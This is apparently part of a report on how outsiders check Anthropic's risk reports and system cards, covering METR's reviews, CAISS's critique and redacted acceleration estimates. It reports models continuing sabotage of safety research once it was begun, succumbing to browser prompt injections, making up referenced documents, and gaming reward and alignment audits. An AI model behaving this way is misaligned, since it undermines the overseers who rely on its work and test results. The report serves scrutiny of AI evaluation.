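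The conclusion can be right even if the evidence offered for it is weak, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader is initially 80% confident that the model falls short of the threshold, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that the survey would produce this result 90% of the time if the model does fall short and, because of the wording and the follow-ups, 30% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92%. That leaves an 8% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, which is too high to call "very low". Now suppose that a model able to replace junior researchers would have only a 5% chance of going unnoticed through months of public use. The lack of reports then multiplies the odds by about 20, to 240 to 1, and the chance that the model has crossed the threshold drops to about 0.4%.

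The lack of reports is also imperfect evidence, because a company that had automated its research might keep quiet about it, and most users lack an AI developer's tools. But the claim was about replacing an ordinary junior researcher, and it would be surprising if a widely available model could do that without anyone noticing.

Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6 before this evidence existed. It is also weak evidence about the next model. METR notes that neither the risk report's claims nor its own review applies to Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model. The same survey might have given the same result for a model that could replace Anthropic's researchers. In the second part of the commentary on the system card, thezvi reached a similar view from public information, writing that releasing Opus 4.6 was correct but that the process was "breaking down" and wouldn't reliably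 give the right answer for Opus 5.

Anthropic had better evidence than it put in the risk report. In the system card, it mentions a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. METR saw examples of these mistakes and further analysis of how staff used the model, and considered both meaningful evidence of lower risk. It still needed the outside evidence to conclude that the risk was very low. Without it, METR says, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and rated some of the issues as critical if the answers weren't good enough.

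### The correction Anthropic was expected to make

METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. The original assesses the risk report as it stood that day. The updated version assumes that Anthropic will say that one participant never directly answered the question and will add the word "modest" to the description of the improvements. In the original, METR treats the miscounted answer as a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence. In the updated version, METR has no issues with the presentation and mentions the miscount only in a footnote and an appendix. METR recommends that people read the original.

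It is unclear whether Anthropic made the changes. METR's announcement in May still described them as expected, and neither organisation appears to have confirmed them since. METR promised a further review only if the new text materially affected its opinions, so the absence of one doesn't show whether the changes were made. Anthropic has corrected the February report on another matter. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August risk report raised one of the February ratings from "very low" to "low" because the company had overlooked the platforms it uses to collect human feedback.

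The expected changes also don't cover the system card, which gives the same result as "0 of 16" in one place and "none of the 16" in another. The card's changelog lists corrections as small as a tenth of a percentage point, so if Anthropic corrects the count there, readers should be able to see the change.

### What readers could have found without METR

Some of the survey's weaknesses were public from the start, though not always in the risk report:

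| Fact | Where it first became public |
|---|---|
| Anthropic asked 16 people whether the chance was over 50% | System card, repeated in the risk report |
| Five first said that replacement was likely or already possible | System card |
| Anthropic contacted those five again | System card |
| One of the five never directly answered | METR's review |
| The lowest available answer was "<50% chance" | METR's review |
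| The survey's title, opening and table label pointed towards an answer | METR's review |
| The question was about "modest" improvements | METR's review |

A careful reader of the system card could therefore have worked out that "0 of 16" was the count after follow-up, and that a participant who answered no might have put the chance at 49%. But they couldn't have known that participants had no way to express greater confidence, or that one of the sixteen noes wasn't an answer to the question. Someone who read only the risk report would not have learned about the first answers, although the report points to the relevant section of the card.

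None of the usual reasons for secrecy explains why Anthropic didn't publish the questionnaire. Staff may speak more freely if they know their individual replies will stay private, but Anthropic could have published the questions and the number of people who chose each option without revealing who said what.

METR received only summaries of the conversations with the five participants, so its finding that nobody came under strong pressure depends on Anthropic's account of them. It didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the underlying evidence out of the public report. It also lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to examine closely whether AI research is a good early proxy for those fields.

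Anthropic could have removed sensitive information from the review or, for this pilot, vetoed its publication, but it did neither. A veto would have been hard to hide, because Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way. The published criticism suggests that Anthropic was willing to let METR publish an unflattering verdict, but readers can't tell whether METR softened any of its wording because it knew about the veto. METR wants future agreements to let the developer remove sensitive details but not block a review.

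## Outside readings of the Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card

METR could show that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer because Anthropic gave it unpublished details of the survey. Most readers have only the system card. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic published on 9 June 2026, shows how much these readers can check. Both names refer to the same model. Fable 5 is the public version, with filters that block or reroute risky requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant filters for Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small number of partners.

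The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, published a close reading of the card. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a team led by Michael Riegler compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and checkable it was. CAISS also tests models, and Simula's *CAISS reports* lists an audit of the Norwegian language model Borealis, but for this analysis it worked only from documents. When it published the analysis, Anthropic had shut both models down because of a US export-control order, so outsiders had little else to examine.

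### Results that outsiders can't repeat

CAISS found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. These depend on Anthropic's own test software, on large computing budgets, or on settings the public API (the interface that developers use) doesn't offer. Anthropic acknowledges this for two tests. Mythos 5 scored 59% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, but some questions take it longer than the hour the API allows. The longest problems in GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over long texts, are too long for the API.

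The public could use Fable 5, but its filters interfered with testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators using the API got refusals on some tasks, which they could either count as failures or pass to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its launch, the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index.

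The data company Surge AI reported that Fable 5 fully solved 29.8% of the tasks in GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents. Anthropic got lower scores when it tried to repeat the result with its own set-up, and it published both results in the card.

These are tests of ability. The safety claims that CAISS questioned are simpler to check, because readers can compare the card's summary with its tables.

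### The summary beside the tables

CAISS's most serious charge is that Anthropic reported safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". It names three:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Earlier models | Executive summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing sabotage that the testers had begun | 14% | Mythos Preview 2%, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 both 1% | Doesn't mention it; calls behaviour "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview" |
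| Successful prompt injections in a web browser, with the safeguards then in use | 6.5% | Mythos Preview 2.0%, Opus 4.8 0.5% | Doesn't mention browsers; calls the model broadly comparable to both |
| Appropriate responses in long conversations about self-harm, through the API | 54% | Mythos Preview 70%, Opus 4.8 61% | "Some regressions" |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 as an agent doing AI safety research. When the model started a task from scratch, it never sabotaged the research. AISI also used prefilling, which means writing part of a model's output for it. The testers gave the model a record in which it seemed to have already begun sabotaging the project, and observed whether it continued.

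CAISS's summary says that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely to compromise safety research tasks than older versions. But that figure applies only to sabotage that the testers had begun, and only when Mythos 5 is compared with Mythos Preview. The summary also omits an improvement in how often Mythos 5 partially refused to help with safety research, which was 7.2% of cases, compared with 14.6% to 18.1% for the other models.

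A reader can be fairly confident that Mythos 5 is worse on this test, but not that it is seven times worse. AISI's statement doesn't give the number of runs, though a rate that rounds to 1% requires at least 67. If there were 100 runs per model, a difference of 14 cases to 2 would rarely happen by chance, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 30.

AISI was uncertain what the result meant for real use, but called it noteworthy because a model might start misbehaving by accident, for instance by misunderstanding what a user wants, and then continue. Anthropic printed AISI's statement at length, including this concern. In its own list of key findings, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 will "more readily continue" such behaviour, and that it did not consider this "fully novel or actively dangerous". The executive summary omits the result, as does the alignment passage in Anthropic's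 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, which describes the level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8".

That description may be accurate as an average. It rests on an automated audit of about 2,900 simulated sessions, and a large change on one narrow test may not show up in an average. Still, Anthropic could have reported the change in one sentence: "In an outside test, Mythos 5 never started sabotaging safety research, but when sabotage was already under way, it continued 14% of the time, compared with 1% to 2% for earlier models."

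### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. In the executive summary, Anthropic highlights Mythos 5's record result on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attackers given 100 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against Mythos 5, compared with 6.1% against Mythos Preview and 9.6% against Opus 4.8. But later in the card, Anthropic says its models have been close to the maximum on this benchmark for several releases and warns that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security".

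Its harder tests use attackers that adapt to the model. Without extra safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding tasks and 0.82% when the model operated a computer. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded about 7% of the time in both areas, while attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded slightly less often than those on Mythos 5. The summary correctly cites both areas as examples of Mythos 5 falling between the other two models.

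It leaves out the third area, web browsing. Anthropic built 129 browser test environments and allowed ten attempts in each. With the safeguards then in use, at least one attack got through in 25 environments, compared with 8 for Mythos Preview and 5 for Opus 4.8. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic calls Fable 5 its "most robust generally-available model" against prompt injection, but Opus 4.8, which was also generally available, was safer in the browser. Anthropic had developed new safeguards that stopped every attack on Mythos 5 in this test, and planned to deploy them.

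The summary omits another exception in its reference to "coding and computer-use safety tests". Mythos 5 refused 90% of malicious requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the other two models refused about 95%. The difference is only about three prompts out of 61, and Mythos 5 was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work.

CAISS's summary describes the model and its safeguards as less effective against prompt injection, without distinguishing between these tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the same tables more favourably in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thought that Mythos 5 matched the previous best and avoided the regression in Opus 4.8, but he was "quite sad" about browser use. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Mythos 5 looks worse than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never released to the public, but mostly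 better than Opus 4.8, which people were using.

Mowshowitz also objected that Anthropic ran its agent safety tests only on Mythos 5. Anthropic wanted to measure the model without its filters, but most people would use Fable 5 with the filters on.

Anthropic also dropped a row of results from this card that it used to report from Gray Swan's benchmark, for attacks by the user instead of a third party. It explained in a footnote that the section is about third-party attacks. This is reasonable, but readers can no longer follow that score from one card to the next.

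### Self-harm and invented context

The charge is weakest on self-harm, because Anthropic mentions the regressions in the summary. The fall from 70% to 54% could also be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points.

The longer trend is more worrying. In order of release, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 74% of the time, Mythos Preview 70%, Opus 4.8 61% and Mythos 5 54%. If the margins are 95% intervals, each drop from one model to the next could be noise, but the total drop of 20 points is slightly too large to be noise. Readers can see this decline because Anthropic retests older models when it updates a test and, unlike Google, publishes each model's rate.

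Anthropic's policy experts also found problems with Mythos 5. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, and Anthropic describes these substitutes as clinically contested. It was also more likely to bring up a diagnosis, such as depression, that the user hadn't mentioned.

In the summary, Anthropic writes that changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions in its own app, "largely dealt with" these issues. That is fair for the app, where Fable 5 responded appropriately 96% of the time, compared with 85% for Opus 4.8. But outside developers write their own instructions, and without Anthropic's, Fable 5 responded appropriately only 58% of the time. The new instructions also did less to fix one problem, treating self-harm as an effective way of coping.

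Mowshowitz doubts the test measures the right thing. He thinks the best reply breaks Anthropic's policy at least 5% of the time, which would make a score of 96% too high, and that some of the "unsafe" answers through the API may be better for the user. If so, part of the measured regression is actually an improvement. Readers can't check this from the card, because it gives the scores without the conversations.

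He also found a regression that CAISS's summary doesn't mention. Anthropic tests how often a model makes up material, such as a document, that a request refers to but doesn't include. Mythos 5 did so 18% of the time, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 6% for Mythos Preview. In its key findings, Anthropic calls the model's overall honesty and factuality "comparable to recent models".

CAISS's charge therefore holds for the sabotage and browser results, and this result strengthens it. However, the card includes all of these regressions, with numbers and comparisons. Simula reports that CAISS found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, the regressions in most categories of forbidden content were not statistically significant. CAISS also concluded that Anthropic gives more information than OpenAI and Google about contamination and comparisons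 with competitors' models.

### Test answers in the training data

Despite that praise, CAISS says Anthropic stopped disclosing some details about contamination. The April card for Mythos Preview, which has a whole section on the problem, supports this. Anthropic checked SWE-bench, a family of tests based on real software problems, for answers the model seemed to have memorised, and removed the suspicious problems. At its main setting, this check removed 8% to 15% of each test and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic left out the MMMU-Pro benchmark because many of its images were in the training data and it couldn't determine how much this mattered.

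Anthropic ran the model on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, without search tools, and it still answered 24% of the questions. Some of those answers came from deduction, so Anthropic counted only the short ones and estimated that the model had memorised at most about 15%.

The June card has no contamination section. For SWE-bench, Anthropic refers readers to the April card, which describes the method but can't show what Mythos 5 memorised. The BrowseComp section gives no new estimate. This missing information matters more when models' scores are close. On SWE-bench Pro, the harder version, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Mythos Preview 77.8%, a gap smaller than the largest correction in April.

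Anthropic kept other precautions for Humanity's Last Exam, blocking websites that discuss the questions and searching the transcripts for copied answers. It also made one claim more cautious. In April it wrote that SWE-bench Pro had "no" public leakage of answers, and in June it changed this to "reduced". CAISS is right that some details disappeared, but they concern ability more than safety.

Comparing cards directly can also mislead. Mythos 5 did no better than Mythos Preview on OSWorld, a test of using a computer, even though Anthropic reported 79.6% for Mythos Preview in April and 85.0% for Mythos 5 in June. For the June results, Anthropic had fixed a bug in one of the model's tools and let the model write longer answers. Mythos Preview scored 85.4% under those conditions. Readers can tell because Anthropic published the old model's new score and explained the change in a footnote.

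### What changed after June

Outside readers got Anthropic to change one safeguard within two days. In the first version of the card, Anthropic disclosed that the safeguard would secretly make the model less helpful to people building advanced AI models. Mowshowitz reports that it was supposed to affect only 0.03% of queries, but that users were angry that Anthropic might alter their results without telling them. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced it with a visible switch to an Opus model and recorded this in the card's changelog. CAISS's summary still criticises the hidden version and doesn't mention the replacement.

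Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 answers one of Mowshowitz's objections, because it includes attacks on Fable with its fallback switched on. He reports in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that the fallback was a weak point, because 21 of the 29 successful browser attacks worked against the older model that had taken over from Fable.

Fable 5.1 scored much lower than Fable 5 on some safety evaluations. In long conversations about biological weapons, the rate of safe responses fell from 94% to 73% through the API, but only from 92% to 89% in Anthropic's app. As with self-harm, a reader who looked only at the app's results would miss most of the regression. On tracking and surveillance, the rate of safe responses fell from 96% to 73%.

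Anthropic also changed which models it used for comparison. In the key findings quoted by Mowshowitz, Mythos 5.1 shows slightly more misaligned behaviour than the newer Claude Opus 5, but less than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Listing the regression first is an improvement on the June summary. But the comparison leaves out Mythos Preview, which had behaved slightly better than Mythos 5, so readers can't tell from it whether Mythos 5.1 behaves as well as Mythos Preview did. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a different model, Opus 5.5, to compare evaluation awareness.

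The wording of the risk rating is also hard to follow. In April, Anthropic called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but higher than for previous models". In the June summary it wrote that its assessment "remains that risk is low", although Mowshowitz checked and found the rating was still "very low". In September, Anthropic said the risk was now "low rather than very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Someone comparing only the June and September summaries would see "low" in both and might not understand what had changed.

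### Errors that no reader could find

Readers could find all these problems because Anthropic had published the relevant numbers and wording, but they couldn't have detected a test that gives the wrong score. Mowshowitz points to a version of Opus that Anthropic had trained and that exploited loopholes to earn rewards. It passed Anthropic's automated alignment assessment with a slightly better overall score, so its results in a system card would have given readers no reason to worry.

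In the 5.1 card, Anthropic lists seven blind spots in its automated audit, including very long tasks and situations with several AI agents. Mowshowitz adds that the AI models that run and grade the test conversations may share blind spots with the model they are testing. Readers learned only through Anthropic's own published audit that about half of its training environments for computer use rewarded cheating or left openings for it. Anthropic had checked the environments with older models that couldn't find the loopholes, and hadn't checked again when newer models could.

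Readers also cannot notice a test that Anthropic never mentions. As an unusual check on the June card, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to many internal staff discussions and asked it whether the alignment section was a fair summary. According to the model's review, which Anthropic published, the section included every substantive concern the model had found. The review also states that Anthropic had kept some details vague for competitive reasons, and had expected some of the regressions as side effects of other improvements.

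An outside reader couldn't have learned that from the tables. But the reviewer was Anthropic's own model, and it mistakenly wrote as if it were the model under review. Anthropic thought the review was slightly too positive, given the list of possible concerns the model had supplied with it, but did not print that list alongside the review.

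## The August 2026 risk report and its redacted evidence

Anthropic let one of its models compare the June system card with internal discussions that no reader had seen. METR, an outside organization, later made a similar comparison for the company's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026. METR read a private version with more detail on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public and private versions leave quite different impressions, though they don't contradict each other.

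The 186-page public report covers February to July 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) highlighted the statement that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production software. Anthropic also said that AI made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as low. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found noticeably less conviction behind that rating than before, because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated.

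### Just under two

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

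The public sentence was true of Anthropic's best estimate, but it would have been equally true if that estimate had been 1.3. A reader who guessed the midpoint between 1 and 2 would have concluded that Anthropic was halfway to doubling its speed, when Anthropic estimated that it had almost doubled it. The lowest answer in the February staff survey, "below 50%", was imprecise in the same way.

The public wording also hid the uncertainty. Suppose the best estimate was 1.95 and typically off by about 0.3 in either direction. The chance that the true figure was above 2 would then be about 43%. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, so it would have put the chance lower, but it did not consider a figure above 2 implausible.

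Unlike "about two," "less than two" shows which side of 2 Anthropic thought it was on. Anthropic could have said both by writing, "Our best estimate is just under 2 and is more likely too high than too low, but we may already be above 2." A competitor would learn nothing about how to do research from that sentence, and Anthropic let METR publish the substance of it less than three months later.

The difference between 1.5 and 1.97 matters because 2 was the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted text.) The threshold has two conditions:

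- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The cause is plausibly AI doing the research, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

This threshold covers the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which METR said Anthropic had overlooked in its February report.

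Anthropic's public sentence described only the present, but the first condition also includes what Anthropic expects, so a company with a speed-up close to 2 may already have met it. If the speed-up grew by 0.1 a month, a company at 1.5 would reach 2 in five months. A company at 1.97 would get there in about nine days, so it would almost certainly expect to.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, twelve weeks after the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old speed, those twelve weeks were enough time for more than five months of progress at the old rate.

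The September system card for Opus 5.5 gave readers slightly more information. In its summary, Anthropic said only that its measures didn't show a sustained doubling due to AI. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the card also estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) This gave readers a lower limit as well as an upper one, which is much more useful than either alone.

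### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR wrote its review as part of a larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa adds that this was more access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

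The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, where the instructions are clear and someone can grade the result. METR was unsure how far the gains carry over to more open-ended work.

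Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from an index of benchmark scores. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one number. The index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more. A simple average wouldn't work, because few models take every test and developers keep replacing easy tests with harder ones. If enough models have taken both old and new tests, the index can connect them, which readers of Google's model cards can't do.

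METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A reader who replotted METR's graph put the new trend at 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

The industry as a whole was already progressing quickly in the earlier period. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, a month after METR's baseline begins. A high rate is harder to double than a low one. However, Anthropic itself may have progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it should.

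### What the interval leaves out

METR's figure of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other ways of doing the analysis give a wider range:

| Speed-up | What it is based on |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | METR's main analysis of the index |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The same analysis, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Other assumptions about how difficult the tasks are |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers included |
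| 1.3 to 3 | METR's overall judgment of what wouldn't surprise it, including evidence it couldn't publish |

The interval covers only errors in the models' scores, which can be several points. Epoch AI, for example, scores Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range of 152 to 158. The interval doesn't cover the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the scale.

The scale matters because nobody knows how far apart two levels of difficulty are. If a company's best model reaches level 4 on a test one year, level 5 the next and level 7 the year after, progress has doubled only if the step from 5 to 7 is twice as big as the step from 4 to 5. If levels 6 and 7 are barely harder than level 5, progress may not have sped up at all. METR tried several assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well. Readers therefore can't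 tell from the data alone whether the speed-up was near 1.1, which is hardly any, or near 2.9.

METR gave two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 may be too low. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so they are worst at measuring its newest models, on which the claim of faster progress depends.

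Anthropic's progress may have sped up, or it may have made one large jump with the Mythos models and then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz points out that a reader with only the public models could have argued for the single jump. The unreleased models in METR's graph make that very hard to believe. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card for a Haiku model, to 1.9.

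However, dprkay found that a jump combined with a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also matches the points quite well. Because a jump happens only once, this reading implies slower progress from now on than METR's does. dprkay could test the idea because Anthropic had let METR publish the scores of models that outsiders couldn't use. Those few scores didn't reveal how Anthropic had built the models.

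### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The threshold also depends on what caused the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

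If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, AI alone speeds progress up by a factor of less than 2. The factor is 1.8 if AI is credited with 80% of the added speed (1 + 0.8), or about 1.7 if it is credited with 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.7. This is one reason people can accept METR's figures and still disagree about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. Someone who thinks AI must account for the entire doubling could say it hadn't. Cotra, who asks whether overall progress has doubled and whether AI is a plausible cause, thought it had.

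Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls on the company's Slack, where they voted with emoji. The average answer for October was that people did their own work about 12 times as fast with the best internal model. METR gave very little weight to these polls, as it had to the productivity estimates in the February survey.

Even if the staff were right, the company wouldn't necessarily be improving its models 12 times faster. Suppose half of a project's time is desk work and the other half is waiting for training runs. If the desk work goes 12 times faster and the waiting doesn't change, the project takes 0.5 ÷ 12 + 0.5, or about 54% of the original time, which is about 1.8 times faster overall. Doing more experiments can also help less than it seems to. One researcher said that people now tried far more of the ideas they used to skip because each took a day or two to implement,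 but those ideas may well have been the less promising ones.

### Evidence that only METR could see

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists what METR had seen but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

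Set beside what METR did publish, the gaps look like this:

| Subject | In the public report | Missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of improvement | Index scores, including some for unreleased models | Key intermediate measures |
| Causes other than AI | METR's judgment that faster growth in compute wasn't responsible | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI's contribution | METR's overall guess of about 80% | Figures for the separate stages of training |
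| Bottlenecks | METR's finding that nothing it saw would prevent further acceleration | The details behind that finding |
| Future models | Staff reports of early signs that AI could soon contribute on its own to the most important parts of training | Forecasts |

Readers can at least see from the table which kinds of evidence they are missing. METR says that its descriptions cover every redaction important to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without giving away the content. But readers can't tell from the table which conclusions the missing evidence supports. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the full case for acceleration was stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

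Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is commercial, but it is also partly about safety if faster progress elsewhere is dangerous. It is convincing for algorithmic progress, where a competitor might learn from even a rough figure which kind of research is productive. It is less convincing as a reason to withhold whether the redacted measures, taken together, indicated a value above or below 2. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

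Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the missing evidence would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. He defended the redactions, saying the information was commercially sensitive and might help competitors speed up.

A month later, Anthropic gave the same answer to the British parliament. The chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science had asked on what basis Anthropic made the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that withholding this material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. White also wrote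 that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This is some evidence that METR didn't misread the material, but it doesn't help outsiders check METR's work, because they can't see the material that both organisations were looking at.

With so much missing, METR's independence matters more than usual. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the models, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR hadn't reached a conclusion on this, but it disclosed the change, so readers know that nobody outside Anthropic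 has established how the computing power was divided.

METR's earlier criticism of the February report is better evidence that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic than the finding that the rate of progress had doubled. A finding that embarrasses a developer is usually a sign that the evaluator is independent, but it is hard to tell whether this one embarrassed Anthropic. A doubled rate of progress is worrying for safety but may attract investors, and Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever.

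Well-informed readers still disagreed about how much the report should change their views. Lifland and colleagues, a group of forecasters, all changed their forecasts to say that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Even the most bullish of them had previously given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Mowshowitz changed his mind only slightly, because the companies' own statements had already led him to expect a result like this. He was glad that Anthropic had allowed the study, even with the redactions, but thought Congress should subpoena the full version.

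### A review with nothing removed

METR had reviewed another part of the August report two weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the argument that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes after comments from Anthropic, but didn't change any of their conclusions.

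In October, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of the risk report. They had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced that it was giving METR employee-like access, and didn't have that access themselves. They could therefore assess whether Anthropic's argument followed from the evidence in the document, but not whether Anthropic had described the evidence correctly or left some out. METR had seen far more in November, so there was far more that Anthropic might want to remove, even if it was no less open than in October.

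The same caution applies to the risk report itself. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz was moderately reassured by how many problems Anthropic had chosen to disclose, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". The October review couldn't test that presumption. The November review could test it only for automated research, where it found the missing estimate.

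### Crossing the threshold by expectation

In early November, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for research sped up by AI. METR published its two documents on 5 November, and the next day Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met it. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

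Anthropic's policy allows this because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. Anthropic therefore didn't have to withdraw its August statement, which was about the speed-up so far. But readers can't check the new statement, because METR had to leave the forecasts for future models out of its report.

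## Outside evaluators who test a stated claim

METR has seen forecasts that readers would need to check Anthropic's new statement. METR could tell readers whether the forecasts support the claim without revealing them. This is a form of partial disclosure, in which a developer lets a few outsiders see what the public can't and the outsiders report what they found.

Readers can seldom test a stated claim with public documents alone. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 public claims by 12 developers using only the information released alongside them, and found that only 21%, or about 13, were directly verifiable. An outside evaluator can verify more, but how much more depends on what the developer lets the evaluator see and publish.

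### The assurance checklist

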